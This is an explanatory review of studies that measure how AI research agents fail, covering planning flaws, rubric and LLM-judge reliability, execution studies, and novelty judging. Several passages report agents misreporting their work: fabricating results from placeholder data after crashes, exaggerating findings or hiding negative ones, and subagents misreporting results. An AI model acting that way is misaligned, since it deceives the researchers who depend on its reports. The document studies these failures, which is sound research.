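Missing details are twice as common as missing baselines by number of plans, missing baselines are four times as common by number of rubric items, and the two are tied by number of complaints. All three counts are correct, but comparing a figure from one count with a figure from another doesn't show which failure is more common.

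Even within a single study, the failure rate depends on whether it is measured per review or per paper. In *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), volunteer researchers reviewed 140 papers written by an automated system. They flagged an integrity problem, such as an invented citation or result, in 47 of 282 reviews (16.7%), and those flags covered 39 of the 140 papers (27.9%). The rate per paper is higher because a paper could have several reviews, and one flag was enough for it to count.

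### How Fei and colleagues counted failures

The most detailed counts come from AutoResearchEval, Fei and colleagues' collection of 800 research runs. They started with 5,878 papers and built 100 tasks in seven fields, including biology, chemistry, medicine and geophysics. Seventy tasks are open-ended questions, and the other 30 have a numerical target, such as the best published score on a prediction problem.

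Eight systems attempted every task once. Each system consists of a model and a harness, the software that lets the model edit files and run code. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen3.7-Max, GLM-5.2, MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran in Claude Code, GPT-5 mini ran in Codex, and Gemini 3.5 Flash ran in Gemini CLI. A run averaged about 92 steps, from forming a hypothesis to reviewing the finished report.

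Experts developed the list of 45 failure patterns by reading complete runs, writing down what went wrong, and grouping their notes until new runs added no new patterns. Three experts then labelled 50 runs independently and revised the definitions over five rounds. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.85 by the last round.

An AI agent with access to each run's files judged the full collection. It had to support every problem with evidence such as a log line or an exact number. In a separate step, a model matched each problem to one of the 45 patterns or to none. A pattern counted as a hit if the judge presented the failure as established, and it counted at most once per run. There were 12,712 hits, or about 16 per run.

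On the 50 runs the experts labelled, the judge agreed with them on individual patterns at a kappa of 0.75, compared with 0.53 for a model that read only the transcript, in a single pass. Access to the files mainly helped the judge find more failures. It caught 80.7% of those the experts had marked, while the single-pass model caught 63.5%.

### Why the rates may be too high

The judge had to list at least 28 problems in each analysis, including at least three about ideation and ten about execution. An automatic checker normally rejected any analysis that fell short, and the judge then had to find at least five more problems. The labelling step could leave weak problems unassigned to any pattern, but a quota still encourages a judge to report problems it would otherwise leave out.

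The validation figures also suggest that the rates are inflated. The judge's accuracy was 92.1%, and the experts agreed with 85.4% of the failures it reported. Assuming these figures pool all 45 patterns, they are consistent only if the experts marked about 24% of the possible combinations of run and pattern. Out of 1,000 combinations, the experts would mark 240. The judge would find 194 of those, miss 46 and wrongly report 33 others, which makes 79 errors and an accuracy of 92.1%.

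In the full collection, the judge marked 12,712 of 36,000 combinations, or 35%. The 50 runs may have contained fewer failures than the rest, or the judge may have been harsher on the full collection. If the extra marks are spread fairly evenly across patterns, the order of the patterns is more reliable than the rates. Fei and colleagues do not report agreement for individual patterns, so readers cannot check whether the spread is even.

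### Failures in planning

The table covers the patterns that most closely match failures in a research proposal. The middle column counts full hits plus partial hits, where the judge raised a failure but qualified it.

| Failure | Runs with a hit | Including partial hits | Hits per 100 runs, lowest to highest system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable metric | 68.1% | 72.5% | 64–74 |
| Shallow literature search | 54.9% | 75.8% | 45–71 |
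| Experiment that does not test the hypothesis | 52.5% | 63.4% | 46–60 |
| Missing baselines or ablations | 46.8% | 67.1% | 36–64 |
| Unfalsifiable hypothesis | 44.6% | 53.3% | 40–53 |
| Invented or untraceable evidence | 26.4% | 41.0% | 13–61 |
| Frame-lock (no alternatives explored) | 23.0% | 61.6% | 12–35 |
| Infeasible plan | 9.9% | 21.4% | 3–24 |
| Redundant discovery | 1.9% | 4.0% | 0–5 |

The ranking depends partly on how sure the judge had to be to count a failure. Including partial hits moves shallow searches above unsuitable metrics and raises frame-lock from seventh place to fifth. Infeasible plans and redundant discoveries stay at the bottom either way.

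Those two rates are low largely because of the tasks, which left out most infeasible research. The tasks were open questions from published papers, mostly recent ones, so the agents had little opportunity to choose a question settled long ago. Gupta and Pruthi found far more repetition (24%) in proposals on broad topics. The judge may also have missed some repetition, because recognising it requires knowing the earlier work. The agents themselves would often not have found that work, because more than half of the runs had a shallow search.

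The 44.6% rate for unfalsifiable hypotheses is striking for the opposite reason, because Fei and colleagues had written the agents' instructions to prevent them.

The most common failures in the whole collection occur after planning. In 82.5% of runs, the agent found a serious flaw in its own work but delivered the report without fixing it. In 78.1% it exaggerated its findings or hid negative ones, and in 77.5% it drew a conclusion that its method did not support. A standalone proposal has no findings to exaggerate, so these rates are weak evidence about proposals.

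### Rates and shares

Fei and colleagues report some results as a share of all hits instead of a percentage of runs. The two are easy to confuse. Unsuitable metrics occurred in 68.1% of 800 runs:

0.681 × 800 ≈ 545 hits

545 ÷ 12,712 ≈ 4.3% of all hits

The share is small because each run has many other failures. If every run had all 45 patterns, each pattern would have a rate of 100% but a share of 2.2%.

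Comparing a share of hits with a rate can produce absurd results. Fei and colleagues sort the patterns into four groups by cause. The engineering group, which includes infeasible plans, crashes and broken files, accounts for 7.9% of hits, while infeasible plans alone have a rate of 9.9%. A reader who missed the change of unit would conclude that infeasible plans were more common than the whole group that contains them.

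### Differences between systems

The systems differed much more on some failures than on others. Unsuitable metrics occurred 64 times per 100 runs for Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash and 74 times for Qwen3.7-Max, a difference that chance alone could produce with 100 runs per system. Invented evidence ranged from 13 to 61 per 100 runs, which is far too wide a spread to be due to chance.

The harness may explain part of the second spread. The only two models that ran outside Claude Code had the highest figures, 61 for GPT-5 mini and 37 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The six models in Claude Code ranged from 13 to 25, and those differences could be due to chance.

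A related pattern, in which an agent makes up figures or tables while analysing its results, is better evidence that the models themselves differ. In the same harness, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 each did this in 3 runs out of 100, compared with 29 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 36 for Qwen3.7-Max.

Total hits ranged from 1,396 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 1,818 for Qwen3.7-Max, or 14 to 18 per run. Fei and colleagues argue that the failures all the systems share come from the models and not from any particular harness. These failures appeared under three harnesses, so it is unlikely that one harness caused them. But each model ran in only one harness, so the study can't separate the model's effect from the harness's for any given model.

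Zhang and colleagues found a similar contrast when they compared 117 papers by three coding agents with the agent's files and plan for each one. Their count of bad references includes both invented papers and real ones cited with wrong details.

| Share of papers | Codex, GPT-5.4 | Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | Kimi Code, K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results or settings do not match the files | 5% | 31% | 77% |
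| Invented or incorrect references | 8% | 36% | 72% |
| Experiments too small to support the claim | 41% | 26% | 82% |
| Work carried out does not match the plan | 21% | 18% | 33% |

In both studies, systems differ most in how often they make things up. The highest rate is about 15 times the lowest for mismatched results and nine times the lowest for references, but about three times the lowest for undersized experiments and twice the lowest for departures from the plan.

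Codex invented the least, but it did not have the best experiments. It planned 5.7 experiments per paper, about half as many as Claude Code, and often presented its work as a pilot study. It therefore had less to misreport, but also less evidence. Kimi Code planned the most experiments, 13.2 per paper, and had the highest rate of every failure in the table.

### Failed rubric items in written plans

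A rubric can measure failures in a research plan before anyone carries it out. In Goel and colleagues' scheme, a plan passes a rubric item only if the relevant part violates none of their seven guidelines.

This rule is strict because a plan can address a requirement and still fail the item. Suppose the plan for the geography experiment must include a fair comparison, and it includes "a suitable baseline with the same amount of computation". The item fails because the plan doesn't specify the baseline. One item can violate several guidelines, so there can be more violations than failed items.

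The table gives the percentage of items that machine learning plans failed, according to three LLM judges. All of these models are now dated.

| Model that wrote the plans | Judge: Claude Sonnet 4 | Judge: Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge: GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.7% | 90.2% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 76.8% | 64.4% | 81.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 70.6% | 56.0% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5 | 63.3% | 42.8% | 54.5% |

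The measured failure rate can depend as much on the judge as on the model. GPT-5's plans fail 63.3% of items under the judge that grades them most strictly, and Qwen3-30B's plans fail 64.4% under the judge that grades them most leniently.

Human experts were far more lenient than any of the three LLM judges. On 100 of the goals, they failed only 26.2% of the items in Qwen3-30B's plans, because they tended to pass an item if the plan addressed it at all. The LLM judges agreed with 89–98% of the experts' fails but only 22–49% of their passes. An LLM-judged failure rate on this rubric therefore includes most of the items an expert would fail, but also many that an expert would pass.

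Goel and colleagues also plotted the scores for each guideline while they trained Qwen3-30B to write better plans. Before training, its plans most often violated the guideline that requires a detailed, specific solution. Training made the plans more specific, better justified and less prone to overlooked flaws, and it slightly improved their consistency and ethics. For cost-efficiency, the scores Qwen3-30B gave its own plans rose, while those from Claude Sonnet 4 fell.

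GPT-5 did better than Qwen3-30B and Grok 4 on all the guidelines. The trained Qwen3-30B did better than its untrained version and Grok 4 on most of them, but worse on cost and about the same on ethics and consistency.

This breakdown is more reliable for some guidelines than for others. On the machine learning plans, pairs of judges agreed fairly well about whether a plan handled a requirement at all (kappa 0.57–0.59). They agreed less about whether it was specific enough (0.33–0.42), and least about whether it had overlooked flaws (0.25–0.28) or cost too much (0.20–0.25).

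### The rates side by side

The next table collects the available figures. Units differ between studies, so readers can compare rates only within a study. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Failure | Source | What the rate counts | Models | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague method | Goel and colleagues | Rubric items that violate the guideline on detail | Qwen3-30B before training | Highest of seven guidelines |
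| Vague method | Ma and colleagues | Rewritten specifications not ready to implement | GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% |
| Missing baselines or ablations | Fei and colleagues | Runs | Eight systems | 46.8% |
| Unsuitable metric | Fei and colleagues | Runs | Eight systems | 68.1% |
| Experiment does not test the hypothesis | Fei and colleagues | Runs | Eight systems | 52.5% |
| Unfalsifiable hypothesis | Fei and colleagues | Runs | Eight systems | 44.6% |
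| Experiments too small | Zhang and colleagues | Papers | GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6, K2.5 | 49.6% |
| Unrealistic assumptions | – | – | – | – |
| Infeasible plan | Fei and colleagues | Runs | Eight systems | 9.9% |
| Invented evidence | Fei and colleagues | Runs | Eight systems | 26.4% |
| Invented or incorrect references | Zhang and colleagues | Papers | GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6, K2.5 | 8–72% |
| Missing prior work | Fei and colleagues | Runs with a shallow search | Eight systems | 54.9% |
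| Repeated work | Fei and colleagues | Runs | Eight systems | 1.9% |
| Repeated work | Gupta and Pruthi | Documents with a confirmed close match | Stanford agent, early AI Scientist | 24% |

The 86% for vague methods measures how often GPT-5.6 Sol failed to repair a known gap, not how often models leave one.

Unrealistic assumptions have no rate at all, because neither Fei and colleagues nor Goel and colleagues have a separate category for them.

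### Which orderings agree across studies

In several studies, models were weaker at designing experiments than at other parts of research. Unsuitable metrics, mismatched experiments and missing baselines are all among the most common planning failures in AutoResearchEval. Zhang and colleagues had AI reviewers score the 117 papers on nine qualities, and experimental rigour scored lowest for all three agents. The plans that Huang and colleagues graded also met fewer requirements for experimental design than for methods, whichever model wrote them.

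Poor design is also more common than infeasibility in AutoResearchEval, but it is less clear that this holds elsewhere. In *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows*, GPT-5's ideas scored 85.72 for detail and 18.87 for feasibility. These are average scores, so the feasibility score doesn't mean that four out of five ideas were infeasible.

The two studies also use "feasibility" differently. Fei and colleagues count a plan as infeasible if it badly underestimates the time, computing power or complexity involved. The typical feasibility problems in *Probing Scientific General Intelligence* include a component with no stated training objective and steps with no account of how data passes between them. A capable agent could fill in these missing details and finish the project. Much of the apparent conflict disappears if the low feasibility scores partly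 measure vagueness.

Vagueness is hard to rank by frequency. It was the most common violation for one small model in Goel and colleagues' study, but neither AutoResearchEval nor IdeaAMBIG reports how often plans are vague. Zhang and colleagues still told their agents that vague implementation details are "the #1 weakness" of AI-generated ideas, citing the Stanford study, which listed vagueness first but gave no counts.

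LLM judges may also miss omissions more often than they miss faults in what is written. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. If judges of research plans have the same weakness, the rates understate how common missing details and baselines are.

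### From whole runs to proposals

AutoResearchEval labels complete runs, so a failure it records may come from the execution rather than the plan. Zhang and colleagues found that 23.9% of papers departed from their plans, for example because the code lacked a planned baseline or the agent skipped an ablation. The 46.8% rate for missing baselines therefore probably includes some good plans that the agents carried out badly.

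Fei and colleagues are less confident in their rates for missing baselines, frame-lock and redundant discovery, because identifying these patterns depends on judging an agent's reasoning. A contradiction between a report and its code is easier to establish.

The published rates combine the open-ended tasks with the 30 that had a target. On the tasks with a target, agents had less freedom to choose a metric and no web access, so the rates for open-ended research alone could be quite different. Every run also had a fixed time limit, which may have caused some of the shallow searches. The eight models do not include the newest ones of late 2026. The rate of invented evidence varied widely among the eight, which suggests that this rate in particular could change quickly from one model to the next.

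### Comparisons with people

Few of these rates have a human equivalent. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI checker on 2,500 published machine learning papers and found an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. That figure isn't comparable with the 16 hits per run in AutoResearchEval, because the checker counted individual mistakes in papers that had passed peer review, while AutoResearchEval counted types of failure in unreviewed work, using a judge that had to meet a quota.

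In the sequel to *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I*, human and AI reviewers scored proposals by people and by three AI models, which is closer to a fair comparison. But a quality score doesn't show whether a proposal lacked a baseline or assumed something false. The four human reviewers also correctly identified 79% of the AI-written proposals, so their opinion of AI could have influenced their scores.

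## What happens when the ideas are carried out

A reviewer who calls an assumption unrealistic is making a prediction that an experiment may disprove. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues tested such predictions by paying researchers to carry out some of the ideas from their 2024 study.

### The execution study

Forty-three researchers completed a project, 24 with an AI idea and 19 with a human one. Each named some preferred topics and received a randomly chosen idea from those topics, without learning whether an AI or a person had written it. They had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper. They earned $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus and worked an average of 103 hours. Another 58 researchers, who also did not know the source of the ideas, reviewed the papers and code. Each project received four or five reviews.

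The table shows the average scores out of 10 before and after execution. The "extra fall" is how much more the scores of the AI ideas fell than those of the human ideas.

| Measure | Human, before | Human, after | AI, before | AI, after | Extra fall for AI ideas | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 | 1.04 | 0.025 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 | 1.84 | 0.001 |
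| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 | 1.83 | 0.003 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 | 1.35 | 0.004 |

The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the source of an idea had no effect. All four *p*-values are below the usual threshold of 0.05, even after a correction for testing several measures.

Before execution, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on every measure. After execution, the human ideas scored higher on all four, but none of the differences was significant in a test that counted each idea once (*p* from 0.18 to 0.59). Si and colleagues also ran a test that counted each of the 181 reviews separately, and there the human ideas scored significantly higher on everything except novelty. The first test is more trustworthy, because reviews of the same project all depend on one paper and so are not independent. The study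 is therefore good evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas, but weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

The executed ideas had novelty scores close to the averages for the whole 2024 study, so the fall in scores probably doesn't come from choosing an unusually overrated sample. The earlier scores were also a poor guide to which ideas would succeed. Most correlated only weakly with the later scores, and for AI ideas the correlation for excitement was moderately negative.

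### What the participants changed

Participants could change the details of an experiment but not the proposed method, and Si and colleagues checked every change. Participants made an average of 2.9 changes to the human ideas and 3.1 to the AI ideas.

| Type of change | 19 human ideas | 24 AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 11 | 18 |
| Metric | 5 | 13 |
| Human evaluation replaced with automatic evaluation | 0 | 6 |
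| Model | 10 | 12 |
| Numerical settings | 7 | 7 |
| Baselines | 6 | 4 |
| Analysis | 4 | 7 |
| Details of prompts | 13 | 7 |

Per idea, participants changed metrics about twice as often for AI ideas, but changed prompt details more than twice as often for human ideas. The human proposals may have been vaguer about prompts, although the numbers are small.

The clearest difference was in feasibility. Six AI ideas called for people to judge the model's output, and the participants replaced these evaluations to save time and money. One of them, "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting", called for recruiting native speakers and cultural experts, which a reviewer in 2024 thought could be a major contribution. The participant used an LLM judge instead, and a later reviewer complained that nobody could tell whether the outputs had improved. But these six ideas explain little of the overall result,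 because the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly further when Si and colleagues left them out.

The rule about changes affects the results in two ways. Participants repaired some faulty plans, for example by adding stronger baselines or choosing a more suitable dataset, so the scores understate how much those faults matter. But participants couldn't try to improve a method that failed, as a researcher normally would, so the study measures how good the ideas were as written rather than how useful they were as starting points.

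One idea was so vague that the participant assigned to carry it out had to invent the details of the method. Si and colleagues stopped that project and excluded it, so the scores don't include the worst case of vagueness.

### Weaknesses that appeared after execution

Before execution, reviewers often assumed that a method would work. One wrote that the AI idea "Conceptual Pivot Prompting" would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that it was hard to predict whether they would. After execution, the idea averaged 4.0 overall.

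Reviewers of the finished projects found several problems that the earlier reviewers had overlooked:

- "Empathetic Cascading Networks" did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy.
- "Temporal Bias Decay Simulation" did not use the same metrics as other work, which made comparison difficult.
- "Contrastive Semantic Pivot Prompting" had only the simplest baselines.
- "Adaptive Contextual Pruning" needed a great deal of computation.

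Only the first of these clearly required an experiment to detect. A careful reader can often spot a weak baseline or an unusual metric in the plan, and can estimate the computation from the number of model calls. Yet Si and colleagues found that the 2024 reviewers had almost entirely overlooked missing baselines, missing ablations and heavy computation. Counts based on reviews of written ideas probably understate these failures.

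Poor execution probably doesn't explain the larger fall in the AI ideas' scores. Reviewers rated the two groups of projects almost equally on faithfulness to the original idea (6.48 for human ideas and 6.42 for AI ideas) and on code quality. However, participants spent about 19 hours longer on the human ideas, and there were so few projects that one very good or careless participant could noticeably shift an average. All the ideas were about prompting, and all the AI ideas came from the agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so newer models or other kinds of research could give different results.

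### Four autonomous attempts

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that both proposed research ideas and carried them out. The system formed each idea by combining two published papers. Six agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro handled ideas, plans and evaluation, and Claude Code wrote and ran the programs using Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4. All of these models are now dated.

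| Area | Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation between agents | Teach players of the card game Hanabi to adapt to an unfamiliar partner's signals | No complete implementation |
| World models, first attempt | Train a planner together with a model of an unpredictable environment | A simpler method replaced the planner |
| World models, second attempt | Train a world model to reproduce what a vision model perceives instead of exact pixels | The baseline was broken |
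| AI safety | Detect jailbreaks by measuring how much a model's answers vary | The detector failed, and a paper about the failure was accepted |

A world model is a network that predicts what will happen next in an environment, so that an agent can plan ahead. In the first attempt, the design called for a planner that would search through possible futures. Experts warned that this would be hard to build and take a lot of computation to run, but the planning agent still recommended it, despite a limit of six hours on one GPU. After an hour, the program had completed less than 1% of its training steps. At that speed, training would have taken more than 100 hours.

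The delay came partly from the plan and partly from the code. The planner could handle only one situation at a time, but the training code gave it many at once. Claude Code then treated the timeouts as an error and switched to a standard method that left out the proposed search.

Even a program that followed the plan faithfully would have shown little, because the plan tested the method on FrozenLake, a simple game in which an agent must cross ice without falling into holes. Both the new method and the baseline had a catastrophe rate of zero, so there was no room for improvement. The plan also underestimated the cost and used only one random seed. A seed determines the chance events in a run, and reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) can go well or badly depending on those events. With one run per method, a researcher can't tell a better method from a luckier run.

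The second world-model attempt also began with a faulty plan. Its baseline, Dreamer, normally learns by acting in an environment and collecting new data as it improves, but the plan trained it on a fixed set of recordings of random actions. Claude Code also mistakenly passed rewards of zero to the program, which left one part of the system with nothing to learn from, and blocked the learning signal from the new training objective. The baseline performed 95% below its established level, and the comparison provided no evidence about whether the idea worked.

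An author of one of the two source papers had given a different warning, that such objectives could miss the fine detail an agent needs for control. The idea was among the first things that author had tried, but a literature search can't find a failed attempt that nobody has published.

The Hanabi idea was based on a misreading of its source paper, which suggested adapting signals to the task or to public observations, but not to unknown partners. The question was still considered important, so the misreading did not doom the project. The project failed mainly because of the coding. The agent, which had been instructed to put everything in one file, wrote only a skeleton and kept returning to an outdated software library.

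The safety idea had the most serious fault in its premise. It assumed that a jailbreak sets a model's safety training against its instructions, so that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes complies. The detector asks the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning and computes their entropy:

*H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …)

where each *p* is the share of answers in one group. If a model gives two refusals, two harmful answers and one evasive answer, the entropy is about 1.05. If it refuses all five times, the entropy is 0, the same as when it answers a harmless question consistently. Models often refused in nearly identical words, and the detector missed 85–98% of the harmful prompts.

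This false premise led to the only successful paper. The experiment mostly required collecting and comparing answers, so it could show that the idea was wrong. The system then changed its research question to why the detector failed. The paper was one of 48 accepted from 254 submissions to Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors. The world-model ideas may have been better, but their experiments couldn't show it.

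Trehan and Chopra chose the safety idea because it looked easy to carry out, but people still intervened during the work. Four attempts can show how a fault in a plan spreads, but they are too few to show how often this happens.

### When agents invent the results

An agent can also hide that an experiment failed. In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave ten machine learning proposals to Claude Code, running on the now-dated Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In eight of the ten, it reported results from synthetic or placeholder data instead of from the real experiment.

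In the logs, fabrication often followed a program crash or a missing software package. The agent generated plausible results and carried on, even when explicitly told not to fabricate anything. One human reviewer became suspicious because random sampling had scored 0.65 when it should have scored about 0.5. An LLM judge found more cases because it could also read the code.

A flawed plan makes such a failure more likely. Suppose a plan for the geography experiment names a dataset that doesn't exist:

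1. The program tries to download the dataset and fails.
2. The agent writes random answers into a temporary file so that it can test the rest of the program.
3. The program now runs and produces a table of accuracy figures.
4. The agent never replaces the temporary file, and the table goes into the paper as a result.

A plan that needs more compute than is available can lead to the same outcome if the program runs out of time or memory. A vague plan can too, if the agent can't implement a step and substitutes the expected output.

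Chen, Xiong and colleagues don't report how many of the eight cases began with a bad plan, and a missing package can stop a good plan too. But feasibility was one of the weaker qualities of the models' ideas. LLM judges gave the six tested models average feasibility scores between 6.65 and 7.11 out of 10, compared with about 9 for consistency with the task.

The judges' scores were also lower for the finished papers than for the proposals. Three models averaged 8.04 to 8.17 overall for their proposals, but 3.75 to 4.70 for papers they produced from start to finish. The tasks and scoring rules differed, so this is only a rough parallel to the human study.

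### Six days on an unpublished question

Later agents had better models and far more resources. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents six days, $3,000 for model use, and GPU credits for experiments. Each agent worked on the central question of a paper that was not yet public, so it couldn't look up the answer. Researchers who wrote the paper then graded the agent's work.

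One question was about the personalities that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data a tabular model was trained on. The graders scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The graders considered the agents' initial ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The agents also did the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, almost entirely without help. The main problems were that they tested their ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and abandoned the most ambitious ideas within ten hours.

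On the second question, the agent rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours. It had 110 hours left but never found a new approach. Instead, it argued that no such detector could exist, which the grader called a "proof by example" fallacy.

A failed test is weak evidence against an idea if the test would often miss a real effect. Suppose one of the six approaches works, but a small experiment has a 40% chance of showing it. An agent that tests each approach once and drops every failure has a 60% chance of discarding the one that works.

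AI reviewers pointed out many of the same problems as the human graders. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats or narrowing their claims instead of designing better experiments. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. Neither started again, although they could have, unlike participants in the Stanford study, who were not allowed to change their methods.

Kirgis and colleagues found no invented results in the final papers. Subordinate agents misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught every case. *MLR-Bench* reported a much worse outcome, with invented results in eight in ten cases, but the two studies used different tasks, models and instructions.

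GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex failed in many of the same ways when given the second question. It did find a dataset with real changes over time or between sources, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, before it could test its best idea properly.

The test covered only two research questions. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Some members of the core team were already known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself without limit, and they disclose this as a possible bias. The test excluded Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in AI research. The results may therefore understate what the leading models of late 2026 can do.

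### Why mathematics is different

In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture by an internal model. The conjecture concerns problems with many constraints to satisfy at once, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof, Researchers Raced* (2026). In a unique game, each constraint links two variables, and the value of one determines what the other must be. Roughly, the result is that no efficient method can always distinguish games in which nearly all constraints can be satisfied from games in which almost none can, unless a large class of famously hard problems also has efficient solutions.

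The proof comes with a version for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture, but they don't have to check each step. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that almost nobody appeared to have understood any of the newly released proofs yet.

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for years towards proving the conjecture, called the paper "horribly written" and its citations "often irrelevant and confusing". In a research proposal, such faults could stop a reader from carrying out the idea. In this paper, they make the proof hard to learn from but can't make it wrong, because Lean checks the formal version.

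The proof was one of many results in OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, not all of which had this protection. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of some of the results, marks those with a Lean version and repeats OpenAI's warning that some of the others "could have issues". Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three in less than 24 hours because of errors.

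The published results also don't show how many attempts failed. OpenAI's Noam Brown wrote of ten earlier results that "we did try other major problems without success" (quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). A failed attempt does little harm if a checker can reject it.

### The value of a cheap and reliable check

A very high failure rate is acceptable when a program can test ideas quickly. Suppose only one idea in 200 is right. If the program tests each idea in a minute, finding the right one takes up to 200 minutes. It would take up to 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work, if a researcher had to spend 100 hours on each test.

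The check also has to be reliable. When good ideas are rare, a check with even a small error rate can pass more bad ideas than good ones, as with the filter for hypotheses based on made-up evidence. Experiments have this problem because a significance test at the usual 5% level can accept a method that does nothing. The proof checker Lean can reject almost every faulty proof if the formal statement is right.

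Producing the ideas can also take little computation. OpenAI estimates that each mathematical result took as much as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*).

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* tested ideas for training language models by using a program to run each idea and measure the trained model's performance. A search that built on the best ideas found methods that substantially beat standard baselines within ten rounds. Reinforcement learning on the same kind of feedback worked less well because the model proposing ideas settled on safe, simple ones, which raised average performance but not the best result.

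This approach depends on a score that reflects the research question. A program can measure whether a training method lowers a model's error, but not whether an explanation of the model's behaviour is convincing. A bad experimental result can also come from a broken baseline or a coding error, as in the second world-model attempt, so the system may discard a good idea. A failed proof doesn't show that a theorem is false either, but the system can quickly try another.

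When experiments are slow, researchers can test far fewer ideas. The 43 participants in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* spent about 4,400 hours in total testing 43 ideas, while the Stanford agent wrote 4,000 seed ideas for each topic. At the participants' rate, testing the seed ideas for one topic would take about 410,000 hours, so researchers have to reject most of them before running any experiments.

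## Finding and correcting the failures before experiments begin

In 2024, neither experts nor models could reliably separate the best ideas from the worst by reading written proposals. Si and colleagues split their expert reviewers into two halves, which agreed 56.1% of the time about the top and bottom quarters of ideas, compared with 50% for guessing. The best LLM judge, the Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranker from their own idea generator, agreed with the experts 53.3% of the time. GPT-4o's agreement with the experts was 50% when it scored ideas directly and 45% when it compared them in pairs.

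Those models are long out of date, but newer ones are still hard to test because experts disagree with each other. Mishra, Sahu and colleagues (2025), in *AInstein*, had 20 AI researchers compare solutions to research problems, and their agreement was only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.24). Goel and colleagues compared the majority verdict of three LLM judges with that of experts and found a kappa of 0.297. The two tasks differed, so these figures don't show that models agree with people better than people agree with each other. Si and colleagues also warned that a judge could be more consistent than people but consistently reward something irrelevant.

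### How the wording of a prompt changes novelty verdicts

Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, avoided part of this problem by testing whether a judge's own verdicts are consistent. The six judges were GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They either decided whether a single idea was novel or chose the more novel of two.

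Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?*, the October 2026 announcement from the institute behind the study, gives the sizes of the three pools of ideas:

- 154 ideas came from accepted papers in the top tenth of their research area at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. Most of each paper's reviewers praised its originality and none disputed it.
- 145 ideas came from rejected papers in the bottom tenth, with the opposite pattern of comments.
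- Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote another 154 ideas in a single attempt each, knowing only the research area.

The largest change came from removing one piece of context from the judge's prompt. Both versions asked which of two ideas was novel, but only the first included the fact that conference reviewers had found one novel and the other not. On pairs of one human idea and one AI idea, GPT-5.4's accuracy was 52.6 percentage points lower without this context, and its verdict changed on 55.8% of the pairs.

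The judge compared each pair of ideas six times, three times in each order. Even splits counted as wrong, so some of the drop could come from ties rather than from choosing the wrong idea. Either way, a researcher who used the second prompt would have got a different result for more than half of the pairs.

A prompt that helps one judge can harm another. The standard prompt included a warning not to give credit for trivial changes. When Sternlicht and colleagues removed that warning and had the judges rate human ideas one at a time, GPT-5.4's score rose from 66.6 to 76.6 out of 100, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80.5 to 73.9.

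The labels are the weakest part of the study, because Sternlicht and colleagues assumed that every AI idea was less novel than the human idea paired with it. A computer science professor who didn't know the source of the ideas checked 30 pairs, including 25 that the strongest judge had got wrong, and chose the human idea every time, though this check relied on only one expert. The judges' instability doesn't depend on the labels, because if a judge gives two different verdicts on the same pair, at most one can be right.

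The instability matters most when researchers use such a judge to show that a new idea generator beats an old one. In these comparisons, changing only the judge's prompt changed a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average. It shifted the share of pairs won by the stronger generator by up to 29 percentage points.

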